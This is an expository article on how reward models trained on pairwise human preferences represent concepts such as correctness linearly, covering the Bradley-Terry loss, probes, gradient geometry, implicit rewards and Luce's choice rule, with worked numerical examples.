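# Linear representation of concepts and preferences in reward models trained on pairwise comparisons

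## Reward models, pairwise comparisons and the meaning of "linear"

A reward model is a language model trained to score text roughly as people would. Developers show people two responses to the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and adjust the model until it tends to give the preferred response the higher score. The trained model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward. Developers then use the reward to train chatbots, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the chatbots pick up whatever traits raise the reward.

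It is often unclear what a reward model favours. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about what mitochondria do in a cell. One response correctly says that they generate energy, while a longer, more technical one wrongly says that they make proteins. The reward model RM-Mistral-7B scored the correct response at 1.23 and the wrong one at −0.92. The ranking is right, but the correct response is also shorter, so we can't tell from these two scores whether the model favoured correctness, brevity or both.

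Researchers study the vectors a reward model computes on its way to the score. Much of their work is based on the idea that a quality such as correctness corresponds to a direction in the space of those vectors. A linear function, which multiplies each coordinate by a fixed weight and adds up the results, could then recover that quality. Whether this is true of reward models depends a good deal on what "linear" means.

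### From text to a score

Most reward models begin as an ordinary pretrained language model, that is, a network that has already learned to predict text. The network cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds one vector per token, the hidden state, which in a model of 8 billion parameters typically has 4,096 coordinates. A language model turns the last of these vectors into probabilities for the next token. To make a reward model, developers replace that output stage with a single weight vector w, the reward head:

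r = w·h + b

Here h is the hidden state at the last layer and the last token of the response, b is a constant, and w·h is the sum of the products of matching coordinates of w and h. From here on, "hidden state" means this vector unless another layer is named. The last token is the natural choice because the network processes text from left to right, so only the vector there can depend on the whole response. Training usually adjusts w and the network that produces h together.

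The term "reward model" also covers other designs. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists outcome reward models, which estimate at every token whether the final answer will be right, and process reward models, which score each step of a chain of reasoning. Some developers prompt a chat model to act as a judge. The type trained on pairwise comparisons, which is the most common, uses a single linear head on a single final state.

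### Training on pairs

The training data are preference pairs: one prompt with two responses, one marked chosen and one marked rejected. People supply choices and the model has to supply scores, so something must connect the two. The usual connection is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every item a positive strength p and assumes that item A beats item B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as e^r turns this into

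P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equivalently, the log-odds of preferring A (the logarithm of the probability of choosing A divided by the probability of choosing B) equal r_A − r_B. The rewards for the two mitochondria responses differ by 2.15, so the predicted probability of preferring the correct one is about 0.90. Because only the difference matters, adding ten to every reward would not change any probability. A score of 1.23 therefore means nothing by itself, and the constant b cancels.

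The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the choice people made. If the model scores both responses equally, the loss is 0.69. If it scores the chosen response two points higher, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it scores it two points lower, the loss rises to 2.13. Training lowers the average loss over all the pairs, and Lambert notes that developers commonly make only one pass through the data to avoid overfitting. They also tend to discard the strength of each preference, even when they collect it, so the label is the same whether an annotator found a response far better or barely better. The label also doesn't record why the annotator preferred that response.

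A trained reward model has two main uses. In best-of-N sampling, a chatbot writes N responses and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. In RLHF, a reinforcement learning algorithm updates the chatbot so that high-reward responses become more likely.

### What is linear before anyone looks

Put the formula for the reward into the log-odds and one gets

r_chosen − r_rejected = w·(h_chosen − h_rejected)

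The quantity in brackets is the difference vector of the pair. The log-odds of the model's preference are therefore a linear function of the difference vector, even if the reward model was trained on labels chosen by coin flip. Fitting a linear function to the last hidden states to predict what the model prefers just recovers w. If the model agrees well with its annotators, the same function will predict their choices too. The architecture guarantees this linear relationship, so finding it is not a discovery about how networks represent preferences. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for analyzing the internals of reward models, uses this fact and builds all of its tools around w.

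Networks such as Llama rescale the final vector by its overall size just before the head acts on it, so the reward is exactly linear only in the normalised vector. A few models also have no single w. ArmoRM, one of the two models that Nadaf examined, has 19 output directions for different objectives and a gate that mixes them according to the prompt.

The architecture leaves nearly everything else open. The vector w is one direction in a 4,096-dimensional space, and the states can vary in the 4,095 dimensions orthogonal to it without changing the reward. Correctness and politeness might each have their own direction, or the network might combine them into a single representation of "good response" long before the final layer. The architecture also doesn't constrain the earlier layers, whose vectors go through more nonlinear processing before they reach the head. When Nadaf applied w to the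 earlier layers of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the gap between chosen and rejected responses reached half its final size only about nine tenths of the way through the network.

In ordinary language models, too, some linear structure is built into the architecture and some is not. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) points out that the best-known theorems on linear concepts cover only the last layer, because the model's output stage is linear there. Experiments mostly find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and there is no settled explanation for this.

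### Probes and difference-of-means directions

The standard tool for finding a quality is the linear probe. A researcher freezes the trained network, collects its hidden states for many responses labelled for the quality (as correct or incorrect, for example), and fits a linear classifier to predict the label from the hidden states. If the classifier does well on responses it was not fitted to, the quality is linearly decodable. How to tell a good probe score from a trivial one is discussed further with the studies of helpfulness and correctness.

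A simpler method is to average the states of the responses that have the quality and subtract the average for those that lack it. This difference of means is the usual way to get a concept direction, a vector meant to represent the quality.

The two methods often disagree, and *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) explains why. Suppose "cat" and "happy" each add their own vector to the hidden state, and the two vectors are not perpendicular. A probe perpendicular to the "happy" vector can still detect "cat" perfectly, because "happy" has no effect on its output. But that probe does not point along the "cat" vector, so the best vector for detecting a feature can differ from the vector that the feature adds.

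How well a direction classifies statements is a poor guide to what it will do when added to a model's hidden states. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used true and false statements about cities to find two directions, one by difference of means and one by logistic regression. Each was then added to the hidden states of LLaMA-2-13B while the model judged false statements about Spanish vocabulary. A score of 1 would mean that the model came to call these statements true as confidently as it does true ones. The difference of means scored 0.77 and logistic regression 0.13, although the two classified the statements about equally well. They scored nearly the same in the larger 70B model, so the difference doesn't hold for every model.

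### Three things "linear" can mean

"Linear" can refer to three claims about how a reward model represents a quality. The first, decodability, is that a probe can predict the quality from the hidden state. The second, a shared direction, is that changing only the quality moves the hidden state the same way whatever the prompt. The third, reward dependence, is that moving the hidden state along the quality's direction changes the reward.

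*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) draws a similar distinction for language models between measuring a concept, finding one subspace for it, and intervening on it. Its intervention changes a concept, such as language, in the text the model generates. A reward model generates no text, so the only output an intervention can change is the reward. Lee and colleagues make a coarser distinction, between whether a representation forms and whether the model uses it. They also insist that any such claim name the model, the layer, the feature and the dataset. The choice of feature can affect the result. In one study they review, of a network trained on the board game Othello, probes for "black or white" discs reached 62–75%, while probes for "mine or yours" reached 99%.

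Not every claim requires the one before it. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports vectors that reliably steer language models towards a task even when the logit lens, which reads a hidden state through the model's own output stage, does not reveal the answer. The logit lens is a narrow test of decodability, and a trained probe might have done better, but an effect on the output does not guarantee that a given decoder will find anything.

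### A worked example

Suppose hidden states have only three coordinates, and training has produced w = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and b = 0. A history question and a coding question each have four responses, which are correct or wrong and use British or American spelling. All the numbers are invented.

| Response | History: hidden state | Reward | Coding: hidden state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, British | (2, 1, 1) | 2 | (−1, 2, 1) | 1 |
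| Correct, American | (2, 1, −1) | 2 | (−1, 2, −1) | 1 |
| Wrong, British | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |
| Wrong, American | (0, 0, −1) | 0 | (0, 0, −1) | 0 |

For the correct British answer to the history question, the reward is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 2. The wrong British answer gets 0. The difference vector is (2, 1, 0), and the model assigns a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−2), or 0.88, to the correct answer being preferred. On the coding question, the reward difference is 1 and the probability is 0.73.

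On the history question, the correct answers average (2, 1, 0) and the wrong ones (0, 0, 0), so the concept direction, computed as the difference of means, is d = (2, 1, 0). Its cosine with w is w·d divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths, or 2 / (1 × 2.24) = 0.89. A cosine of 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. On the coding question, the concept direction is (−1, 2, 0), which has a cosine of 0.45 with w and 0 with the history direction. Correctness raises the reward on both questions but moves the hidden state in perpendicular directions.

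So there is no shared direction. A probe along the history direction scores every coding answer 0, whether right or wrong. But one probe can decode correctness on both questions. Averaging over all eight responses gives the direction (0.5, 1.5, 0), which scores every correct answer 2.5 and every wrong one 0.

Something close to this happens in real language models. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained truth probes on Llama-3.3-70B that were nearly perfect on their own kind of statement, scoring above 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. Probes trained on ordinary truths scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to match the user's. A probe trained on all the kinds of statement together did well on each of them. Ying and colleagues take this to mean that a general truth direction exists and that the narrower probes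 missed it. Such a direction need not imply much, because the toy example shows that a joint probe can succeed even when the quality moves the state differently in each setting. Representations may also change within a single setting. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports statements that a model represented as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end.

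Spelling, by contrast, is perfectly decodable but has no effect on the reward. The sign of the third coordinate always identifies the spelling, and switching from American to British adds (0, 0, 2) on both questions, so spelling has a shared direction. But the third coordinate of w is zero, so this direction is orthogonal to w, and moving any distance along it leaves the reward unchanged. A researcher who only ran probes would correctly conclude that the model represents spelling more cleanly than correctness, but would learn nothing about what it rewards.

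Weights in real networks are rarely exactly zero, but the same pattern occurs. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) looked for directions that predict when a language model will give in and change its answer. In one model, the direction's probe scored 0.632, well above the scores for shuffled labels, but removing the direction had no effect. Removing a second model's direction, which scored 0.710, also had no effect, while removing a third's, which scored 0.778, cut the answer changes by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to establish a threshold, but they show that a statistically significant probe score doesn't establish that the model uses the direction.

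### What a cosine with w can tell

At the last layer, measuring the angle between a concept direction and w can partly replace interventions. Adding a vector v to the hidden state changes the reward by exactly w·v, so a right angle means no effect. Any other angle can change with the scale of the coordinates. If we multiply the first coordinate of every state in the table by 10 and divide the first coordinate of w by 10, every reward stays the same, and so does w·d, but the cosine between w and the history direction drops from 0.89 to 0.12. The final normalisation in Llama-type models multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight, so one could make the same change there without altering any output.

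Yao, Li and Liu (2026) attribute the problem to confusing two types of object in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. A concept direction is a displacement of hidden states, while a probe or a reward head is a function applied to them. Both are stored as vectors with the same number of entries, but the cosine between them is meaningful only after choosing how to measure lengths and angles, and training does not determine that choice. Park and colleagues had made much the same point about language models and proposed a way of measuring them that makes independently variable concepts perpendicular.

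In the Skywork model, Nadaf measured cosines of 0.245 to 0.340 between the reward direction and six concept directions: agreement, verbosity, helpfulness, formality, confidence and hedging. These look large, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.016. Adding the concept directions to the hidden states also raised the reward almost linearly, and all six slopes were about 2.9 times the cosine. A linear head would produce roughly this pattern for any vectors added close to it. Confidence and hedging ought to be near opposites, but both point towards higher reward, with cosines of 0.261 and 0.245. Most likely, the six vectors share some component that none of their names describes.

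## What the pairwise loss asks of the hidden states

Comparison training could make all six of Nadaf's concept directions point partly along w without giving any of the six qualities its own direction. We can see why from how a single preference pair changes the reward head and the hidden states.

### The gradient for one pair

Write m for the margin w·(h_chosen − h_rejected), the difference between the two rewards. The loss is then −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^−m) is the predicted probability of the choice people made. Its derivative with respect to m is −(1 − σ(m)). The factor 1 − σ(m) measures the model's error: it is close to 1 for a badly misranked pair, 0.5 for a tie, and close to 0 for a pair the model already ranks confidently. Gradient descent steps against the derivative, so by the chain rule the pair acts on the three vectors in these proportions:

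change in w: (1 − σ(m)) × (h_chosen − h_rejected)

pull on h_chosen: (1 − σ(m)) × w

pull on h_rejected: −(1 − σ(m)) × w

A gradient step moves the head's weight vector w along the difference between the two hidden states, while the loss gradients with respect to those states are equal and opposite along w. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) derives the same expressions.

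In the worked example, w was (0.6, 0.8, 0), and correctness displaced the hidden state by (2, 1, 0) on the history question and by (−1, 2, 0) on the coding question. The history pair has a margin of 2, so the pull on its correct answer is 0.12w, or (0.07, 0.10, 0). The coding pair has a margin of 1, so the pull on its correct answer is stronger, at 0.27w, or (0.16, 0.22, 0). Both pulls point along w, although the two displacements are perpendicular.

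Over many steps, these pulls give the displacements a common component along w. If training added 3w to each of them, they would become (3.8, 3.4, 0) and (0.8, 4.4, 0), and the cosine between them would rise from 0 to 0.79. The displacement for any other quality that annotators prefer, or that tends to accompany what they prefer, would change in the same way. This is a plausible reason that Nadaf's six directions seem to share a component, although the measurements don't test it. The loss exerts no pull perpendicular to w, so it doesn't directly sharpen or erase the spelling coordinate.

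Real hidden states can't move independently, because the network computes all of them from the same weights. To first order, a step of size η on one pair moves the state of any response y by

Δh(y) = η (1 − σ(m)) J(y) (J_chosen − J_rejected)ᵀ w

where each J is the matrix of derivatives of a response's hidden state with respect to the network's weights. The matrices between η and w can turn the pull away from w, and they carry it over to responses that were not in the pair.

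Hong and colleagues found that the length of w stayed near 1, its expected value at random initialisation, in reward models built on Llama-3.2 and Qwen2.5. The margins grew mainly because the hidden states moved apart. This is consistent with w hardly moving while training separated the hidden states along it, though w could also have changed direction without growing. If w hardly moved, its random initialisation largely determined the reward direction in these models.

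### Logistic regression and the maximum margin

If a developer freezes the network and trains only w, the difference vectors are fixed, and the task is ordinary logistic regression on them, without an intercept because b cancels. An intercept would represent a preference for whichever response came first in the data. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) traces this version of the Bradley-Terry model back to 1973 and explains why reward models need it. Estimating a separate score for each of N items takes at least on the order of N log N random comparisons. In preference datasets, each response usually appears in only one comparison, so N responses give N/2 comparisons. This can be enough to train a reward model because every pair helps to fit the same w.

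When w = 0, every pair has the same error, 0.5, so the first step over the full dataset moves w along the average difference vector, which is the difference of means between chosen and rejected responses. Later steps give more weight to the pairs the model still gets wrong.

The long-run behaviour of w depends on whether the data are linearly separable, meaning that some vector ranks every training pair correctly. If one does, doubling it doubles every margin and lowers the loss, so no finite w minimises the loss and w keeps growing for as long as training continues. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that w still converges in direction to the maximum-margin solution, the shortest vector that gives every pair a margin of at least 1. Their main theorem covers linear predictors without an intercept, such as a reward head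 on frozen states.

For large margins, 1 − σ(m) is close to e^−m, so the pairs with the smallest margins contribute almost all of the gradient, and w becomes a weighted sum of their difference vectors.

For the history and coding pairs, the maximum-margin vector is (0.2, 0.6, 0), at 45 degrees to both displacements. A single reward direction can therefore rank the correct answer higher in both pairs, even though their displacements are perpendicular. But suppose that every chosen answer also used British spelling and every rejected answer American. The displacements would be (2, 1, 2) and (−1, 2, 2), and the maximum-margin vector would be (1, 3, 4)/13. Spelling gets the largest weight because it helps to separate both pairs. On either question, this head would score a wrong answer in British spelling higher than a correct one in American spelling.

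*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) points out that predictors with large margins are guaranteed to generalise well. Those guarantees apply to new data from the same source, where the link between spelling and correctness would still hold.

Real training probably stops well short of this limit. The gap between w and the maximum-margin direction shrinks only as 1/log t after t steps, so halving the gap left after a million steps would take about a trillion steps. Language models are usually trained with Adam, an optimiser with adaptive step sizes, and Soudry and colleagues also note that Adam changes the direction w approaches.

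Noisy labels change the limit that w approaches in training. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) explains that training data are almost always separable when there are many more dimensions than examples. A reward head usually has far fewer dimensions than examples, perhaps 4,096 coordinates and 80,000 pairs, and some of the pairs are labelled inconsistently. If three of four annotators prefer A to B, no vector can satisfy all four. The loss from those four labels is lowest when σ(m) = 0.75, which means a margin of 1.10 rather than an infinite one. With enough disagreement, w settles at a finite length where the difference vectors, each multiplied by its pair's error, sum to zero. Every pair then influences the direction of w, not only the pairs with the smallest margins. Training the whole network makes inconsistent labels much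 easier to fit, though the usual single pass limits how much the network can memorise.

### What the loss leaves undetermined

The two responses in a pair share a prompt, so adding a constant to every reward for that prompt, or the same vector to all of its hidden states, does not change the margin between them. The loss therefore constrains the differences between a prompt's hidden states but not where those states lie as a group. A probe fitted to raw states from many prompts may pick up features of the prompts, which cancel when one response's state is subtracted from the other's.

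A higher reward on one prompt than on another therefore doesn't show that the first response is better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends judging reward models by accuracy on held-out pairs, calibration and downstream behaviour rather than by raw scores. Some developers fix the missing constants. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) centres the rewards near zero for each prompt, which helps to stabilise training. Hong and colleagues penalise the squared average reward of each batch, which fixes the overall level but not the level for each prompt. Sun and colleagues propose asking annotators to compare responses to different prompts.

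The loss also does not determine the coordinates of the hidden-state space. For any invertible matrix A, replacing every hidden state h with Ah and w with (Aᵀ)⁻¹w leaves every reward unchanged. Rescaling one coordinate, which lowered a cosine from 0.89 to 0.12 in the worked example, is a special case.

The loss doesn't determine the angles between concept directions either. Stretching the space tenfold along (1, 3, 0) makes the perpendicular history and coding directions nearly parallel, with a cosine of 0.98, yet the adjusted head still gives every answer the same reward as before. So the loss alone can't explain why two concept directions are perpendicular or nearly parallel.

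The three claims about linearity survive such a change. We can adjust a probe in the same way as w, so a decodable quality stays decodable. Two displacements that were exactly equal remain equal, and moving along a concept direction changes the reward by the same amount as before. Only lengths and angles can change. Gradient descent depends on lengths and angles, but these are set by the coordinates that pretraining produced. A cosine measured in a trained reward model therefore depends on pretraining and the optimiser as well as on the preferences.

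### Pairs that lie far apart count for more

Those inherited lengths affect how much the model learns from each pair. The size of the update to w is the model's error multiplied by the distance between the two hidden states. Two pairs the model misranks equally badly can therefore move w by very different amounts. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai et al., 2025) shows that the same distance also sets an upper bound on the update to the rest of the network, provided the network is smooth enough.

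Among pairs with nearly the same error, the measured gradient grew with distance. In RewardBench, a benchmark that sorts preference pairs into categories, the reasoning category had the smallest distances and the weakest gradients. A working program and a broken one may differ by a single line, while a refusal and a compliant answer to a harmful request differ in almost every word.

Their remedy, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by the running average distance and divides it by the pair's own distance. They tried it on two small models, Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, and two training datasets of 80,000 pairs each. Across the four combinations of model and dataset, accuracy on reasoning rose by 3.3 to 7.6 percentage points and average accuracy by 1.2 to 1.7. Accuracy in other categories sometimes fell. With Llama and the Skywork dataset, reasoning rose from 67.1% to 74.6%, but chat fell from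 86.0% to 83.8% and safety from 89.9% to 88.8%.

Without the running average, reasoning accuracy in one Gemma model fell to 65.0%, about ten points lower than with the ordinary loss, because the typical distance drifts during training. NormBT raised the average on the harder RewardBench-2 from 30.1% to 34.2%, but the gain on two other benchmarks was about one point or less.

If the hidden states are frozen and the pairs are linearly separable, giving the pairs fixed positive weights would not change the maximum-margin direction. NormBT thus mostly affects what a model learns in a limited amount of training. Early on, every pair has a similar error, so pairs whose hidden states lie far apart dominate w. The model therefore initially learns to separate refusals from compliant answers faster than it learns to separate sound reasoning from reasoning with one mistake.

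### Linear heads and implicit rewards

The geometry left by pretraining can also help a reward model. A linear head is not the only way to get a reward out of a language model. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), developers train the chatbot itself on preference pairs, and its implicit reward for response y to prompt x is

β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

where π is the trained model's probability of the response, π_ref is the starting model's, and β is a constant. An implicit reward model can have the same network, data and loss as one with a linear head, yet it often ranks new responses less accurately.

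Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, traced much of the gap to wording. With frozen hidden states, one training step on a pair changes the explicit reward of any other response by

Δr = η (1 − σ(m)) h·(h_chosen − h_rejected)

where h is that response's hidden state. A paraphrase of the chosen response gains reward if its state aligns better with the chosen state than with the rejected one, even if it shares no words with either. For an implicit reward model, the change is a sum over pairs of token positions, with coefficients that depend on the tokens themselves. When two tokens differ, the coefficient can be negative, so training on a response can lower the reward of its paraphrase.

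They proved an extreme version of this for the case where the hidden states are frozen, responses are one token long, and both models can fit the training data perfectly. On responses whose token never appeared in training, the implicit model's accuracy stays at 0.5 however long it trains, while the explicit model eventually ranks correctly every pair that the maximum-margin direction does.

In a first experiment, the researchers trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement, using four hand-written versions of each. Both types reached perfect accuracy on the original wordings. On paraphrases, the explicit models stayed perfect, while the implicit ones scored about 0.02, which means they ranked almost every pair backwards.

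A larger comparison used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained on either general chat (UltraFeedback) or mathematics (RewardMATH). The table gives average accuracies.

| Training data | Test data | Linear head | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same source | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 0.665 | 0.602 |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 0.621 | 0.720 |
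| Mathematics | Same source | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 0.505 | 0.517 |

The linear head's advantage is mostly that it is more robust to changes in wording. But when models trained on chat judged mathematics and code, the implicit ones scored ten points higher, and Razin and colleagues do not establish why. They do rule out one popular explanation for the overall gap, that implicit models have a harder task because they must also learn to generate good answers. Implicit models learned to recognise Hamiltonian cycles (routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start) with an accuracy of 0.993, slightly above the explicit models' 0.980, even though they could not generate a single correct one.

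Reward models are also not fully robust to wording. *reWordBench* (2025) reports that minor input changes that preserve meaning or ranking can lower the accuracy of state-of-the-art reward models to well below chance. Training the models to give paraphrases similar scores roughly halved the loss of accuracy on one difficult set of chat examples.

Applying the formula for Δr to both coding answers and subtracting shows that a training step on the history pair changes the coding margin in proportion to the dot product of the two difference vectors. Here that product is (2, 1, 0)·(−1, 2, 0) = 0, so with frozen states, training on the history pair leaves the coding margin unchanged. If correctness shifted the hidden state in the same direction on both questions, training on either pair would help with the other. The near-chance scores of the mathematics-trained models on chat and code are consistent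 with the domains sharing little, but those experiments trained the whole network, and chat preferences involve much more than correctness.

### A contrastive loss with one anchor

Contrastive learning trains a network to place matching items close together and other items far apart. This sounds like what a reward model does with chosen and rejected responses, and the formulas are indeed similar. A common contrastive loss, InfoNCE, which *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025) sets out, starts from an anchor a, a matching item p and several non-matching items n:

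−log [ e^(s(a,p)/τ) / (e^(s(a,p)/τ) + Σ e^(s(a,n)/τ)) ]

Here s is a measure of similarity and τ is a constant. With a single non-matching item, the loss becomes −log σ((s(a,p) − s(a,n))/τ). *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (2025) uses this reduction to connect the two fields. The single-item loss is the pairwise loss of a reward model when τ is 1, s is the dot product, and w replaces the anchor.

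Ordinary contrastive learning gives each item its own anchor, often another version of the same image or sentence, whereas a reward model uses the same anchor, w, for every pair in the dataset. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) prove this equivalence with contrastive learning for simulated control tasks, assuming that the reward is linear in the features and that the features are orthonormal (roughly, uncorrelated and equal in scale). If the features are not orthonormal, a matrix appears between the anchor and the features, much like the one that makes cosines arbitrary.

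Search systems fall in between. *Syntriever* (2025) interprets preference training as pulling the preferred passage towards the user's query and pushing the other away, so the anchor changes with the query. Some researchers use "contrastive" more loosely. For example, the "step-contrastive" loss in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) is a pairwise preference loss applied to two possible next steps in a chain of reasoning.

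With w as its single anchor, the pairwise loss requires only that each chosen response have a larger dot product with w than its rejected partner. The hidden states of two correct answers can therefore lie far apart. A supervised contrastive loss with correctness as the label would pull the hidden states of all correct answers together, which is much closer to requiring a shared direction.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) added one of two standard contrastive terms to reward-model training and reported steadier reinforcement learning afterwards. *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models* (Nath, Slack and colleagues, 2024) tested the contrastive approach more fully. Its extra term raises the cosine similarity between the hidden states at two points in the chosen response, and lowers it between a point in the chosen response and one in the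 rejected response. The idea is that the hidden state of a partial answer should already resemble that of the good ending it leads to.

On mathematics, they compared two 7-billion-parameter reward models, one with the extra term and one without. With the term, the probability that a correct solution outscores an incorrect one rose by about 0.05 and 0.09 on the two benchmarks that supplied the training problems, and by 0.04 on average on five others. On a dataset of helpful and harmless chat, accuracy rose from 68.2% to 70.5%. Chatbots trained with the new mathematics reward model also solved more problems, by 1.7 percentage points on average.

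The researchers then averaged the final states of all the preferred training responses to get a "goal state". Discarding sampled solutions with a negative cosine similarity to it raised the accuracy of majority voting on the MATH benchmark from 55.6% to 59.6%, so a simple direction in these hidden states carries information about correctness. But the comparison was with unfiltered voting, not with the same filter applied to an ordinary reward model, so it doesn't show that the contrastive term created the direction. Nath and colleagues also found that the cosine correlated with the reward on partial answers, which is expected because both are nearly linear functions of the same state.

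Later work has mostly used contrastive terms in other settings. *CLARIFY* (2025), on preference-based reinforcement learning, pulls preferred examples from different comparisons towards each other, which the pairwise loss doesn't do. *CLIPO* (2026) applies a contrastive head to the last hidden states of sampled answers, but it does this to train the chatbot rather than a reward model.

### One direction is enough

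Projecting every hidden state of any trained reward model onto the line through w would leave the rewards, and therefore the loss, unchanged. In the worked example, the correct history answers would land on (1.2, 1.6, 0), the correct coding answers on (0.6, 0.8, 0), and all the wrong answers on the origin. Correctness would then have a shared direction, and the states would no longer encode spelling. In a real model, a polite wrong answer and a curt right one with equal rewards would have identical states after the projection, so no probe could tell them apart.

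Adding directions perpendicular to w would also leave the loss unchanged. The loss favours one useful direction and does not by itself require one per concept. If correctness and politeness have separate directions in a reward model, something else must help explain why, such as what the network learned in pretraining or some regularity in the probabilities behind people's choices.

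## Three assumptions about probability ratios and what each implies

Three assumptions about preference data are easy to confuse because each concerns a ratio of probabilities. Under Luce's choice rule, every response has a fixed strength, and the odds between two responses are the ratio of their strengths. Under constant odds, adding a given quality to a response always multiplies its odds of winning by the same factor. Under the density-ratio assumption, the chosen responses come from one source and the rejected responses come from another. Only constant odds relates people's choices to qualities such as correctness, but it determines very little about a reward model's hidden states.

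### Luce's rule and the cycle condition

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that the probability of choosing an item from any set is its strength divided by the total strength of the set. The odds between two items then don't depend on the other items in the set. With only two items, the rule is the Bradley-Terry model. If people prefer A to B with odds of 2 to 1, and B to C with odds of 3 to 1, the rule implies that they prefer A to C with odds of 6 to 1.

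The log-odds for the comparisons A to B, B to C and C back to A must sum to zero. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves that this is all the rule requires of pairwise choices: a scalar reward can reproduce a connected set of log-odds if and only if they sum to zero around every cycle. The condition is necessary because reward differences cancel around a cycle. It is also sufficient, because we can assign one response a reward of zero and score each of the others by adding the log-odds along a chain of comparisons leading to it. Any two chains to the same response give the same total, since together they form a cycle.

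*Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (2025) gives a simple example of preferences that a reward model cannot represent. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability t. The three reward differences must then be equal and sum to zero, so each is zero. A reward model can therefore represent these preferences only if t is 0.5.

Most preference datasets can't show whether people's choices violate the rule, because they rarely compare the same response twice. To get repeated comparisons, Xing used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots, and treated each chatbot as one item. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of chatbots. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the squared size of the log-odds, whereas sampling noise alone would give about 2.5% (p = 0.008). The effect is small, since the best scalar reward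 lost about 0.0013 bits of information per vote after allowing for noise. The votes also combine many prompts and people, which can create cycles even if every voter is consistent.

Larger violations can make a reward model rank responses in the wrong order. In one of Xing's examples, people prefer A to B and A to C by only 1.5 to 1, because the differences are hard to notice, but prefer B to C by 7.4 to 1. The majority in each comparison supports the order A, B, C. Yet a Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison scores B above A, because B's large win over C outweighs A's two narrow wins. A different mix of comparisons would change the scores. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves more generally that when preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, the best scalar reward depends on which responses developers sampled.

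Luce's rule does not involve concepts, and any list of rewards satisfies it, even a random one. A reward can therefore satisfy the rule without tracking quality. Xing points out that a uniform bias towards familiar formats or concise answers fits the rule perfectly.

### Constant odds make the reward a weighted sum

Concepts can be represented as yes-or-no qualities of each response, c₁, …, c_k. Under constant odds, if two responses to a prompt differ only in quality i, the log-odds of preferring the one that has it are always the same number, λ_i, whatever other qualities the two share.

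By Luce's rule, log-odds are differences in reward, so adding quality i always raises the reward by λ_i. Start from a response with none of the qualities, whose reward is r₀, and add its qualities one at a time. The result is

r(c) = r₀ + λ₁c₁ + … + λ_k c_k

The reward is therefore a weighted sum of the concepts, though r₀ may differ between prompts. Conversely, any reward of this form gives constant odds.

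Suppose correctness multiplies the odds by 4 and politeness by 2. Their weights are log 4 = 1.39 and log 2 = 0.69. From these two measured factors, we can predict that a correct, polite answer beats a wrong, rude one with odds of 8 to 1, and that a correct, rude answer beats a wrong, polite one with odds of 2 to 1, even if nobody has made those comparisons.

Now suppose confidence doubles the odds when the answer is right and halves them when it is wrong, which seems a sensible way to judge. If being right multiplies the odds of a hesitant answer by 4, the rewards are as follows.

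| Answer | Odds against a wrong, hesitant answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, hesitant | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| Wrong, confident | 1 to 2 | −0.69 |
| Correct, hesitant | 4 to 1 | 1.39 |
| Correct, confident | 8 to 1 | 2.08 |

These preferences satisfy Luce's rule, since each answer has a reward. But no weighted sum of correctness and confidence can reproduce them, because the weight on confidence would have to be both 0.69 and −0.69. If right and wrong answers were equally common, the average effect of confidence would be zero, and a researcher who looked only at averages would conclude that people don't care about confidence.

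A network can get round this by computing "correct and confident" as a feature of its own. The reward is then linear again:

r = 1.39 × correct − 0.69 × confident + 1.39 × (correct and confident)

With enough such combinations, any function of yes-or-no qualities can be written as a weighted sum. So a linear reward head is not evidence that people's preferences have constant odds for the qualities we happen to name.

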